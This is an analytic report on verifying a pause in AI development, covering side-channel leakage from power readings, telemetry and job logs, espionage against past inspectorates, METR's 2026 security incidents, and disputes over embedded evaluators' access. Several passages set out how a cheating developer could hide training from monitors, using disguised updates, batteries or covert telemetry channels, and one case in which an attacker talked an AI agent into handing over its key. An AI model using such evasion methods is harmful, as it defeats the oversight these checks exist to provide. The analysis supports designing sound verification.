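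Finally, the inspectorate would depend on the government that grants the clearances. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments rely on the companies they regulate for their operations and sometimes for investments and taxes. A government that wanted a developer's next model quickly could process clearances slowly, or withdraw one from an inspector who asked too many questions. It might also have a genuine security reason that it couldn't reveal, and the inspectorate couldn't tell which was the case. An agreement could discourage such delays by keeping the pause in force until the government had cleared a replacement.

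## How much telemetry and logs reveal

Inspectors can check a pause using power readings, cabling and compute logs. These appeal to developers because they seem to reveal nothing worth stealing, but research on side channels (physical or statistical traces from which someone can infer hidden information) gives some reason for doubt. In small experiments, researchers have identified a model's architecture from the power use and temperature of the chip running it. It is less clear what someone could learn from a large cluster, and this varies by signal.

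### Power readings

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. The chip ran 17 openly available models with 4 to 21 billion weights, along with other kinds of computing. From five seconds of current, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training stood out mainly because of the brief moment in each step when the chip updates the weights. Someone who can see these updates can count them and so learn part of the training schedule.

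Power readings can also reveal customer load. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current on the same type of chip while it ran a very small model. The readings differed depending on whether the chip was idle, processing a prompt or generating an answer. With similar readings from every chip, a rival could probably estimate how busy a developer's service was and whether its customers mostly sent long prompts or asked for long answers.

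Both of these studies were about catching hidden training, but in *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) set out to recover secrets. They read the power and temperature sensors built into one Nvidia A40 chip about seven times a second for two minutes while the chip ran public language models. Their software identified the model's family with 89 percent accuracy on average. Within the two families they examined further, it identified the number of layers and attention heads (the parts of a layer that relate words to one another) without error. When a second program shared the chip, accuracy on those details fell to between 87 and 92 percent.

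A spy would have a harder task, because the largest of these models had about 3 billion weights and the software only had to choose among eight models it had been trained to recognize. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, describes a similar result on rented cloud chips, where power traces revealed model families and variants. These results are good evidence that power readings can identify a known architecture, but weak evidence that they would reveal a new one.

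### Chip utilization

AI chips also report measurements of how they are running. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine of these measurements once a second, including utilization, memory use, power and temperature. Their software recognized training with 98.2 percent accuracy across nine types of Nvidia chip.

They call these measurements "privacy-preserving" because the inspector receives no weights, training data or code. That doesn't rule out inferring a secret from the measurements. Chaudhuri and colleagues used two of the same nine measurements, but took them seven times as often. Memory use may reveal even more, since a model can't be larger than the memory it occupies.

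Nvidia told Chaudhuri and colleagues that customers should switch telemetry off for security-sensitive uses such as confidential computing. A developer that did so during a pause would protect its architecture but also take away the inspector's evidence.

### Network traffic, job logs and layout

An inspector without deep access would see only the volume of network traffic. The volume leaving the site roughly follows customer demand. The volume between groups of chips can give away the size of a model in training, because the calculation that helps an inspector recognize training also works in reverse. In the earlier example based on Meta's Llama 3.1, each group sent 131 gigabytes a second, each exchange took 6.2 seconds, and each weight took up two bytes:

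131 billion × 6.2 ÷ 2 ≈ 406 billion weights.

The model actually has 405 billion parameters. In practice, an estimate would be rougher, because developers can compress the data that chips exchange or divide the model among the chips differently.

A job log adds the amount of computing. Suppose it shows one job on 16,000 chips for 69 days. At the chip speed in the earlier examples, that comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 405 billion weights would have trained on

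3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 405 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens.

Calculating this figure requires both the log and the traffic volume. A rival with both would know how large the model and its training data are, and so what the developer thought was worth paying for. The rival still wouldn't know which data the developer chose or what its training code does.

At least one laboratory has published logs of this kind. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), by Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, describes a dataset from the Shanghai AI Lab that covers 880,000 jobs over six months of 2023, including pretraining. But a laboratory that publishes its own log can choose when to release it and what to leave out. A current log would be more sensitive. According to the War on the Rocks essay, even a series of summary reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records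 of chip outages could show how reliable a country's computing is.

The hardware layout probably reveals little about the models if the developer has followed a chipmaker's standard design. Nvidia, for example, has a reference design built from units of eight racks, each with 72 chips. A custom network would reveal more about how the developer divides up its training.

### From one chip to a large cluster

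Most of these experiments used a single chip, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight at a time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the power use of a whole data center, because operators keep real measurements at that scale private. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then slow down together to exchange results, about once a second. The resulting swings in power use add up across the cluster, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out. With 10,000 chips, the shared rhythm would be 10,000 times as strong as on one chip, but unrelated fluctuations would be only about 100 times as strong (the square root of 10,000).

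The timing of training steps should therefore be easier to see in a large cluster than on one chip. That timing depends on the size of the model, the amount of data in each step, how the chips share the work and the hardware, so a rival who knew only the timing couldn't work out any one of these. The patterns that revealed the number of layers would probably blur in a reading for the whole building, since different chips work on different parts of a large model at once.

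However, size may not protect a developer against better equipment. *Kraken* (2026), by Horváth, Shumailov and colleagues, studies attacks that use the electromagnetic emissions of AI chips. It notes that parallel computing generally adds noise, which makes attacks harder, but it also reports more efficient attacks that account for many parallel calculations at once instead of treating all but one as noise. Gargiulo and Kulp list it among studies that recovered architectures or weights from physical traces. Inspectors don't need electromagnetic readings to check a pause, so the risk comes from an inspector carrying a hidden receiver.

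### Leaking weights and leaking ideas

MIRI's side-channel study looks at how a developer might secretly get data past an inspectorate's monitors. It recommends tolerating a leak of a few thousand bits a second, because blocking every channel would cost far more. The same arithmetic applies to a thief stealing data. The table compares a leak of 5 kilobits a second with the most that a single whole-building power meter could carry if it sent two 16-bit readings a second.

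| Secret | Size | Time at 5,000 bits a second | Time at 32 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 1 trillion weights, one byte each | 1 terabyte | About 50 years | About 7,900 years |
| Model with 70 billion weights, one byte each | 70 gigabytes | About 3.5 years | About 550 years |
| Training recipe | 10 kilobytes | 16 seconds | 42 minutes |

A bandwidth limit can therefore protect weights but not recipes. At 5 kilobits a second, about 2.3 gigabytes could leak during a six-week pause. That is only 3 percent of the smaller model, but enough to hold several hundred million words of customers' conversations.

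Human memory is also too limited to hold a model's weights, as IAPS points out. But ten kilobytes of text is only about 1,700 words, and an expert could probably learn the important parts in an evening.

These rates are for deliberate smuggling. Ordinary power readings don't contain the text of a training recipe, so someone would first have to plant software in the cluster to encode the recipe in the readings. MIRI cites an experiment in which software sent about 1 kilobit a second along a power line by varying a processor's workload.

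The inspector's own telemetry could become such a channel, and detailed telemetry could carry far more data than one meter. Nine 16-bit readings a second from each of 100,000 chips add up to 14.4 million bits a second, enough in theory to transmit the 70-billion-weight model in about 11 hours. Noise in the readings would make this much slower in practice, but the risk is still a good reason to give inspectors a few readings for the whole building instead of a stream from every chip.

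### Ways to reveal less

The simplest defense is to take readings less often. In a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, a meter needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, to detect the rhythm of training reliably. With one reading a second, detection fell from nearly 100 percent to 33 percent. Slower readings might not have stopped Chaudhuri and colleagues, since the models they studied also differed in how much power they used overall. The right rate depends on what the developer has agreed to do. For example, one reading an hour is enough to check an agreement to switch a cluster off.

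The inspectorate could also accept daily totals, which hide both the rhythm and the working day. But Kimpson and colleagues say an energy total puts only a weak limit on how much computing a cheater could hide. Kimpson adds that the limit becomes much tighter if the inspectorate can rerun the declared work, but this would require machines that handle the secret data.

Delaying inspectors' access to logs would protect the developer's plans and schedules. If leading companies are only a few months apart, a six-month-old log would be of little use to a rival. But a six-week pause would be long over by the time the inspector saw the log. Even if the developer handed over hashes of its records immediately, so that it couldn't rewrite them later, the inspector would still discover any cheating too late to stop it.

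Another option is to add random noise to the readings. Suppose a device changes each hourly power reading by about 10 percent at random. Nobody could then say much about a particular hour. But a six-week pause contains 1,008 hours, and the error in the average would be only

10 percent ÷ √1,008 ≈ 0.3 percent.

Noise hides brief events from both rivals and inspectors, but it doesn't hide lasting facts such as average customer load. Both sides would have to trust the device that adds the noise, because a developer that controlled it could use it to conceal a training run.

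Batteries can have a similar effect. A large enough battery between the chips and the meter could flatten the power trace completely, and a developer might install one anyway to reduce strain on the electricity grid. The inspectorate would then need a second meter between the battery and the chips, where the readings reveal more.

Inspectors could also view the records on site without taking copies. There would then be no archive that thieves could steal or that someone could search years later with better software. However, the inspectorate's off-site experts couldn't check the inspectors' conclusions, and nobody can spot a faint repeating pattern in thousands of readings by eye. Approved software would have to look for such patterns on site and report only its alarms.

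Kimpson's software is a promising model for this because it reports only that a chip has departed from its declared work. In one day's recordings, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among customer work, with a median delay of three seconds. But it needs sample recordings of every kind of permitted work, so the developer would have to give the inspectorate a fairly complete list of what it runs. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, monitoring 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. The inspectorate would have to monitor only a sample of chips or use a much higher alarm threshold, because each time it asked the developer to explain an alarm, the answer could reveal a little more of the developer's work.

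Shielding would barely hinder the inspector's work. MIRI's design puts a metal enclosure around each unit of eight racks, with filters on the power cables, metal sheets between racks, and jammers and sensors for stray signals. The cooling water falls through air inside a tank, so sound and electrical signals can't travel along it. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per unit, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the cost of the racks. A site with 100,000 chips would need about 174 enclosures, with parts costing roughly $6 million to $26 million in total, which could be less than the cost of taking apart ten racks to look for hidden devices.

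The design came from three weeks of research, and its author recommends building and attacking a prototype before anyone relies on it. It is meant to stop a developer from cheating, but the enclosure would also make it much harder for an inspector to use a hidden receiver. It can't stop anyone from drawing conclusions from the readings the inspector officially receives.

### Better analysis helps both sides

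The War on the Rocks essay warns that improving software to detect forbidden training also makes it better at finding other information in the same records. Someone could combine those records with satellite images, job advertisements and research publications to work out when a laboratory's next model is due.

Gargiulo and Kulp's work gives a small example of how better detection can reveal more about training. Their software at first caught between 48 and 88 percent of cases, depending on the model, in which training was disguised by spreading brief updates to a small set of added weights through a long stream of inference. They then added a rule that looks for the short dip in power during each update. This raised detection to at least 98 percent, but it also let the software pick out individual training steps more precisely.

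Better analysis can also reduce the amount of data needed, a point the essay underrates. In a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, an older method detected 23 percent of training runs when their rhythm drifted moderately, while the new one detected all of them from the same readings. Gargiulo and Kulp still reached about 95 percent accuracy after cutting their sampling rate by a factor of 256. As the software improves, an agreement could reduce what inspectors collect and require them to delete older, more detailed records.

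Governments might not agree to that. According to the essay, domestic opponents of an agreement would use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance. An inspectorate also rarely gains politically by asking for less information. Reducing the data would be more likely if the agreement set a schedule for it at the start than if it left the decision for later.

### A test that would settle the question

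Baker and colleagues call for pilot programs and red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. The most useful red-teaming here would be a published test of whether experts can recover a developer's secrets from exactly the data an inspector would receive.

A first attempt would take little work because Gargiulo and Kulp have released all 1,610 of their recordings, most of them from known AI models. Other researchers could try to identify which of the 17 models produced each recording. Random guesses would be right about 6 percent of the time. The researchers could then make the recordings coarser until they could no longer identify the model, and check whether they could still detect training.

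That would not show what a large cluster reveals. To test this, a developer would have to supply several weeks of power readings, traffic volumes and job logs from a real training run. One team would search the data for training that the developer had hidden in it. A second would use the data and any public information to try to infer the model's size, its architecture, the amount of training data and the date the run began. A third would answer the same questions from public information alone, to show how much the inspector's data had added. The developer could publish the teams' scores while keeping the correct answers secret.

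If the second team did better than the third only on size and timing, developers would have little reason to refuse to give inspectors telemetry. If the second team also recovered details of the architecture or the training recipe, the organizers could repeat the test with hourly readings or daily totals and see whether the first team could still find the hidden training.

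## How likely foreign intelligence services are to recruit or hack inspectors

Power readings and job logs can harm a developer only if they reach a rival. A foreign intelligence service could get them from an inspectorate by placing one of its own officers there, by recruiting an honest inspector already on the staff, or by hacking the inspectorate's computers. Background checks mainly defend against planted officers. They do less to prevent later recruitment and nothing to prevent hacking.

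The evidence on how often foreign intelligence services recruit or hack inspectors comes mostly from arms control. It includes a well-reported case of intelligence officers planted in an inspectorate and several attempts to get into inspectorates' files and networks. There seems to be no public case of a foreign service recruiting a resident arms inspector. Such recruitment may be rare, or investigators may never have caught anyone.

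### American technicians in Iraq

The best-known planted officers worked for the United States. After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission, UNSCOM, had the job of verifying that Iraq destroyed its missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. Its remote cameras eventually covered more than 300 Iraqi sites. At first, inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect the cameras' tapes. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio.

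Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the American technicians who installed and maintained this system were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the relay stations and placed some of the stations near important points in the Iraqi army's microwave network. For years the antennas picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. The messages were valuable to American military planners but had almost nothing to do with forbidden weapons.

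American officials told Gellman that they had considered the danger of discrediting an international inspectorate. They went ahead because they thought discovery unlikely and did not want to depend on a multinational body for access to Iraqi communications. They did not tell either of the two diplomats who led UNSCOM in those years.

Gellman's sources were anonymous, and one of the two diplomats, Rolf Ekeus, did not believe them. He said that the stations stood in the open and that Iraqi technicians, who took them apart all the time, would have noticed anything odd. The American government neither confirmed nor denied the story. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not discuss whether UNSCOM knew. If Gellman's sources were right, Iraq repeatedly handled the equipment without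 finding the antennas, and a developer that examined an inspectorate's cameras and network taps could also miss hidden hardware.

UNSCOM's technical staff detected short bursts of radio signals whenever American spy planes flew over, but couldn't trace them. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also picked up the signals and guessed that the Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters there. Britain intercepted his message and asked the American National Security Agency about it in May 1997, but got no explanation. The eavesdropping became public almost two years later.

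UNSCOM's leaders did know about a separate eavesdropping operation, which they used to find out how Iraq was hiding its weapons. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that UN inspectors secretly installed equipment that let the United States monitor the coded radio messages of Saddam Hussein's closest security forces. An exasperated White House aide told TIME that "the whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq." The aide had a point, since the forces that hid the weapons also protected Saddam, and the same messages could reveal both activities.

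When these stories appeared, Iraq had already barred the inspectors because of American and British bombing in December 1998. The stories made it harder to restart inspections. The Arms Control Association wrote that they might have fatally damaged UNSCOM's credibility. Its *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a UN panel's advice that UNSCOM employ its own inspectors wherever possible instead of borrowing experts from governments.

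An AI inspectorate would find that advice hard to follow because it would need people who understand both large clusters and surveillance equipment, and governments could lend them far sooner than it could hire them. The Iraq case also suggests that it should worry about the technicians who install its equipment at least as much as its inspectors. A Chinese technician could use the same method against an American developer, and Beijing could cite Iraq as a reason to suspect American technicians.

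### Recruiting someone already in the job

A foreign intelligence service can wait until inspectors have been hired and then approach whoever has the most useful access. The closest recent case involves John Rogers, a senior adviser on international finance at the U.S. Federal Reserve Board from 2010 to 2021, who could read confidential material about interest rate decisions.

The US Justice Department's *Former Adviser to Federal Reserve Board of Governors Sentenced to Federal Prison* gives the government's account of the Rogers case. In 2017 Rogers met Hummin Lee, a Chinese intelligence operative, at a conference in China. Over the following years he met Lee and Lee's associates in Chinese hotel rooms, supposedly to teach classes, and passed on information Lee had asked for. He printed restricted documents for one trip and removed the classification markings from others before emailing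 them to himself. In return he received university posts, money and help with his new wife. In February 2020 he told the Federal Reserve's investigators that he had never shared restricted information outside the Board.

In February 2026 the jury found Rogers not guilty of conspiring to steal confidential information but guilty of making a false statement to investigators, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026) reported. In July a judge sentenced him to 38 months in prison; prosecutors had asked for 60. The Justice Department's announcement of the sentence describes the spying as fact and leaves out the acquittal.

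If the government's timeline is right, it is bad news for an inspectorate. Rogers had been a senior adviser for about seven years when he met Lee, so no background check at hiring could have found the connection. Investigators interviewed him about three years after that meeting, and he was arrested almost five years after the interview.

A foreign service would find it difficult to cultivate someone this slowly during a six-week pause, but it could start as soon as an inspector joined the reserve that short pauses require. Inspectors from a rival country would be even easier to approach, because their own government could talk to them when they went home on leave.

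### Thirteen years at Votkinsk

If living abroad beside a sensitive factory made inspectors easy to recruit, the problem should have appeared under the INF Treaty. From the summer of 1988, each side could station up to 30 resident inspectors at one factory in the other's territory, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Americans went to a missile assembly plant at Votkinsk, about 600 miles east of Moscow, and the Soviets to a rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah. The Soviet inspectors at Magna worked 24-hour shifts at three-day intervals.

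The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports that the American mission at Votkinsk lasted 13 years. A later treaty on long-range missiles then extended it. No theft of secrets through Votkinsk or the Soviet post in the United States seems to have become public.

The Soviet Defense Ministry, rushing to prepare for the Americans, hired a group of young women who had just graduated in languages to work at the inspection post. The Moscow Times (2012) describes lasting friendships and even marriages between the two sides. The article presents these relationships as a happy result of the treaty, but a counterintelligence officer would also have seen them as openings for recruitment.

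The United States prepared for this in the first charter of its On-Site Inspection Agency, which provided for a deputy director for counterintelligence (detecting and stopping foreign spies). According to *Arms Control, With a Heart*, a memoir published by Truthdig and written by Scott Ritter, a former Marine, the agency gave the job to a senior FBI agent. The agent asked Ritter to help set up the program, although Ritter knew next to nothing about counterintelligence. Ritter's boss was then away for several months, which left Ritter in charge. If this was typical, the good record at the two posts was probably due in part to limits on what inspectors could reach, and not only to skilled counterintelligence.

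Inspectors under the INF Treaty had to stay outside the factory buildings, and a glimpse of a missile would not have been enough to build one anyway. The INF posts are therefore good evidence that resident inspectors can work at the perimeter of a site for years without a publicly known loss of secrets, but much weaker evidence about inspectors who would read code.

### The attempt on the chemical weapons inspectorate

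Hackers don't need an inspector's cooperation, but they may need to get close to the inspectorate's office. On April 10, 2018, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports to target the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW was then running tests in the case of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy poisoned in England with a nerve agent.

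According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*, the officers parked a rented Citroën at a hotel next to the OPCW, with its rear facing the building. The trunk held equipment for breaking into wifi networks, identifying users and intercepting their login details, with an antenna hidden under a jacket. Dutch counterintelligence had noticed the men two days earlier, and information from a partner service helped show what they were planning. On the afternoon of April 13, while the equipment was running, the Dutch stepped in and escorted the four men out of the country.

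The OPCW apparently lost nothing. DutchNews.nl (2018) reported that, according to the Dutch intelligence chief, its security had not been breached. The men had also bought train tickets to Switzerland, and one had used his laptop to look up a Swiss laboratory that did work for the OPCW. The Dutch published the details in October, when the American Justice Department was about to announce charges against Russian intelligence officers.

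The host country's intelligence service stopped the attack. Most data centers are far from a capital, where counterintelligence officers can watch foreign embassies, and inspectors might rent an office and housing in the nearest town. A foreign service that found the data center too well guarded could try to hack the inspectors' office from a car parked outside. The Swiss plan suggests that it would also consider targeting any outside laboratory that examined equipment for the inspectorate.

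### Iran and the inspectors' files

Theft from an inspectorate can also help the inspected party cheat. *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022) describes documents showing that Iranian officials obtained confidential reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency between 2004 and 2006. The officials wrote notes on the reports and discussed how to respond, including by falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived. They said they got the reports through "intelligence methods", which could mean a recruited employee, a hacked computer or something else.

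The agency reported a similar problem in May 2025, telling its member states in a confidential report that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analyzed highly confidential agency documents. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* adds that the documents included questions the agency planned to ask in upcoming inspections. The agency's chief, Rafael Grossi, called the acquisition "bad", according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*, and the agency's report warned that it could undermine the agency's work in Iran.

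Iraq had tried much the same thing with UNSCOM. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* describes repeated Iraqi intelligence operations to learn of inspections in advance. Advance notice would be less useful against resident inspectors, who are there every day, but a developer that was cheating would still benefit from knowing which racks the inspectors planned to open, which log entries they would sample and which of its explanations they doubted. It could then keep its violations away from those racks and entries.

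A security breach at an inspectorate can expose an honest developer's secrets and help a dishonest one escape detection. The inspectorate can limit the second problem by choosing its samples at the last moment, so there is no list to steal, but this doesn't protect evidence it has already collected.

### METR's two incidents in 2026

METR is one of the AI organizations that most closely resemble a private inspectorate. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to information those companies had not published. In August, METR described in detail two attacks on its own systems.

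The first began in March, when one of METR's researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had made the server reachable from the internet behind a Google login, but a bug in its software, much of which AI had written, silently switched the login off. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for the key it used to run AI models. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR.

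The key worked only for models already open to the public, and the researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data. METR (2026) says it was slow to notice the theft because its own tests use models heavily and produce many odd error messages. METR also had no bill to pay, so the cost didn't draw attention. An inspectorate could be similarly slow to notice theft, because downloading thousands of log entries may be a normal part of an inspector's job.

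In May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent staff fraudulent messages. At the time, a public website for viewing test results had a bug that could have exposed unpublished data. Some sensitive material about nonpublic models was in the database by mistake. The hackers tested that part of the site, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug, and an independent researcher reported it first.

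METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive data in either incident. This is largely its own assessment, although an outside security firm checked its findings about the March theft. METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public websites from its internal systems.

In March, compartmentalization worked because the researcher who made the mistake had little worth stealing. In May it partly failed because sensitive data had ended up outside the compartment meant to protect it. These attackers appeared to be ordinary criminals. State hackers would probably have been more persistent and less likely to draw attention by using $600,000 worth of credits.

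### Theft by a Google engineer

Developers already face similar risks from their own employees. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he copied more than 500 confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account over about a year from May 2022. The files described Google's AI chips, a custom network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Coverage of the case does not mention model weights.

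A few months after Ding began copying, a Chinese startup offered him a job as its chief technology officer. He later founded his own company in China and told potential backers that it could copy and improve on Google's computing platform. While he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his badge at Google several times to make it look as if he were in the office.

In January 2026 a jury convicted former Google engineer Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*,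 the State Department has also sanctioned his business network, and he is appealing.

The case supports the view that inspectors would add little to the danger. Google had given Ding an account, so he didn't have to break into anything. According to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), his lawyers argued that a large number of Google's employees and contractors could open many of the same documents. The jury did not accept this as a defense, but if it is true, Google was already trusting far more people than any inspectorate would employ. An inspector without an account on the developer's systems could not have copied files in this way.

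### What twenty inspectors add

The number of existing insiders makes a large difference to how much inspectors matter. Suppose, with invented rates, that each insider has a 0.1 percent chance per year of becoming a thief or a spy, independently of the others. For a developer with 1,000 people who have sensitive access, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63.2 percent.

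Adding 20 inspectors who are no riskier than employees raises the risk to 64.0 percent. That increase is small compared with the benefit of proving a pause, and it is the strongest argument that inspectors hardly change the risk.

Now suppose the developer has tightened its security until only 50 people have sensitive access. Foreign services might also try harder to recruit inspectors than employees, because a pass to the building has become scarce, and some inspectors may come from countries whose governments have power over them. If this makes each inspector ten times as likely to be compromised, the chance of at least one compromise is

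1 − 0.999⁵⁰ × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 22.2 percent,

compared with 4.9 percent without inspectors.

| People with sensitive access | Inspectors | Chance of at least one compromise in a year | Average number of compromises a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 63.2% | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 20, as risky as employees | 64.0% | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 20, ten times as risky | 69.9% | 1.20 |
| 50 | None | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| 50 | 20, as risky as employees | 6.8% | 0.07 |
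| 50 | 20, ten times as risky | 22.2% | 0.25 |

Most of the increase for the smaller group comes from the assumption that services target inspectors harder. Without that assumption, 20 inspectors raise the risk only from 4.9 to 6.8 percent, so evidence is most needed on the targeting rate.

Twenty heavily targeted inspectors add 0.2 compromises a year at either developer. At the larger one, the yearly chance of at least one compromise is already so high that they raise it by less than 7 percentage points, as the last column of the table shows. That small increase is a weak argument for inspectors, though, because a second spy can still do harm by taking something the first one couldn't reach.

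The argument that inspectors add little risk weakens as a developer's own security improves, so a developer near Level 5 would have a much better reason to object to them.

These calculations treat every compromise as equally serious, which overstates the danger from inspectors who see less than employees do. Suppose that every compromised employee could take something important, but only one in ten compromised inspectors could. The figure for the smaller developer would then fall from 22.2 percent back to 6.8 percent, so keeping inspectors away from important secrets could cancel out the effect of ten times as much targeting. The figure would fall little or not at all if inspectors read training code every day.

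The sums also leave out hacking, a risk that a smaller team of inspectors would do little to reduce. One break-in at the inspectorate could expose everything all 20 inspectors had collected. If the chance of a serious break-in were 5 percent a year, the 22.2 percent would rise to about 26 percent.

### Finding the real rate

The INF Treaty posts were too small to give a reliable estimate of how often inspectors are compromised. Thirty inspectors at Votkinsk for 13 years come to at most 390 person-years. Even if none of them was ever compromised, the true rate could have been as high as 0.77 percent a year, because at that rate there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing no cases. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 person-years without a case, or 150 years with 20 inspectors.

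Governments could get an answer sooner by pooling what they know about similar jobs. They could count how many people have worked as inspectors, bank examiners and embedded evaluators, how many were approached by foreign intelligence services, and how many agreed to help. Approaches are more common than convictions, so counting them would give a better estimate from fewer years of data. It would also show directly whether services target inspectors more than employees. Much of this information is presumably in secret counterintelligence files, but governments could publish totals without naming anyone.

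An inspectorate could also test itself by hiring hackers to attack its network and having investigators pose as foreign recruiters to approach inspectors who had agreed to such tests when they took the job. If 100 inspectors each received a convincing offer and 98 reported it, that would be better evidence of how inspectors respond to recruitment than decades without a public scandal. Inspectors who knew about the tests might report offers they would otherwise have considered, but that would also make real recruitment harder.

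Neither approach would find every past loss. Gellman's sources described an operation that had run for years before the public heard of it, and counts of known cases leave out spies who were never caught. If only half of all compromises became known, the highest rate consistent with the record at Votkinsk would double to about 1.5 percent a year, above the rate in the example for heavily targeted inspectors. Iran's use of the nuclear agency's reports became known only because Israeli intelligence acquired Iranian documents in 2018, at least 12 years after Iran had obtained the reports.

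## How developers' security objections limit access

Little is known about how often foreign intelligence services recruit or hack inspectors, so it is hard to contradict a developer that calls an inspector's request too risky. Whoever settles such disputes therefore decides what inspectors see. No resident inspector has yet had such a dispute over a pause, but embedded evaluators have been having similar ones with Anthropic and OpenAI since September 2026. These evaluators judge safety practices, such as how a company tests its models and monitors its AI agents. They do not verify a pause by counting chips or looking for forbidden training runs. Their negotiations still show what developers prefer to withhold and how much they concede under public pressure.

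### The September pledges and the October talks

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on September 12 that his company would do the same, according to the AI newsletter thezvi. Later that month the leading American AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord. In it they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), but they did not say how the reviews should work.

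The pledges went well beyond OpenAI's earlier contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything. One excerpt also made the contract's terms confidential, so an assessor could not freely tell the public what OpenAI had declined to show it. As recently as June 2026, METR (2026) noted that its post about a new model needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams. Lawyers might well check such a post for trade secrets, but it is less obvious why the communications team needed a veto.

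In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

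These replies do not refute much of the original report. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers, and a right to redact can have much the same effect as a right to approve if most of the evidence is confidential. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information laboratories most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. The same overlap would exist under a pause, when a log entry for a new training run would be both evidence of a violation and a commercial secret. But an inspector's verdict could be a single sentence with no secrets in it, so a developer would have a weaker case for editing it than for editing an evaluator's report.

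The companies also worried that embedded evaluators would take what they learned to rivals. One of Reuters' sources said the safeguards under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

An employee who escorts an inspector to the power meters does little harm to the inspection, because the reading is the same whoever is watching. An escort would do more harm in an interview, because the escort would learn from the questions what the inspector suspected, and an engineer who knew of a hidden training run would be unlikely to mention it in front of a colleague. The ban on inspectors working at two laboratories at once seems easier to accept.

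### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic published its terms for METR's access on October 15. According to Reuters, six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can challenge those redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

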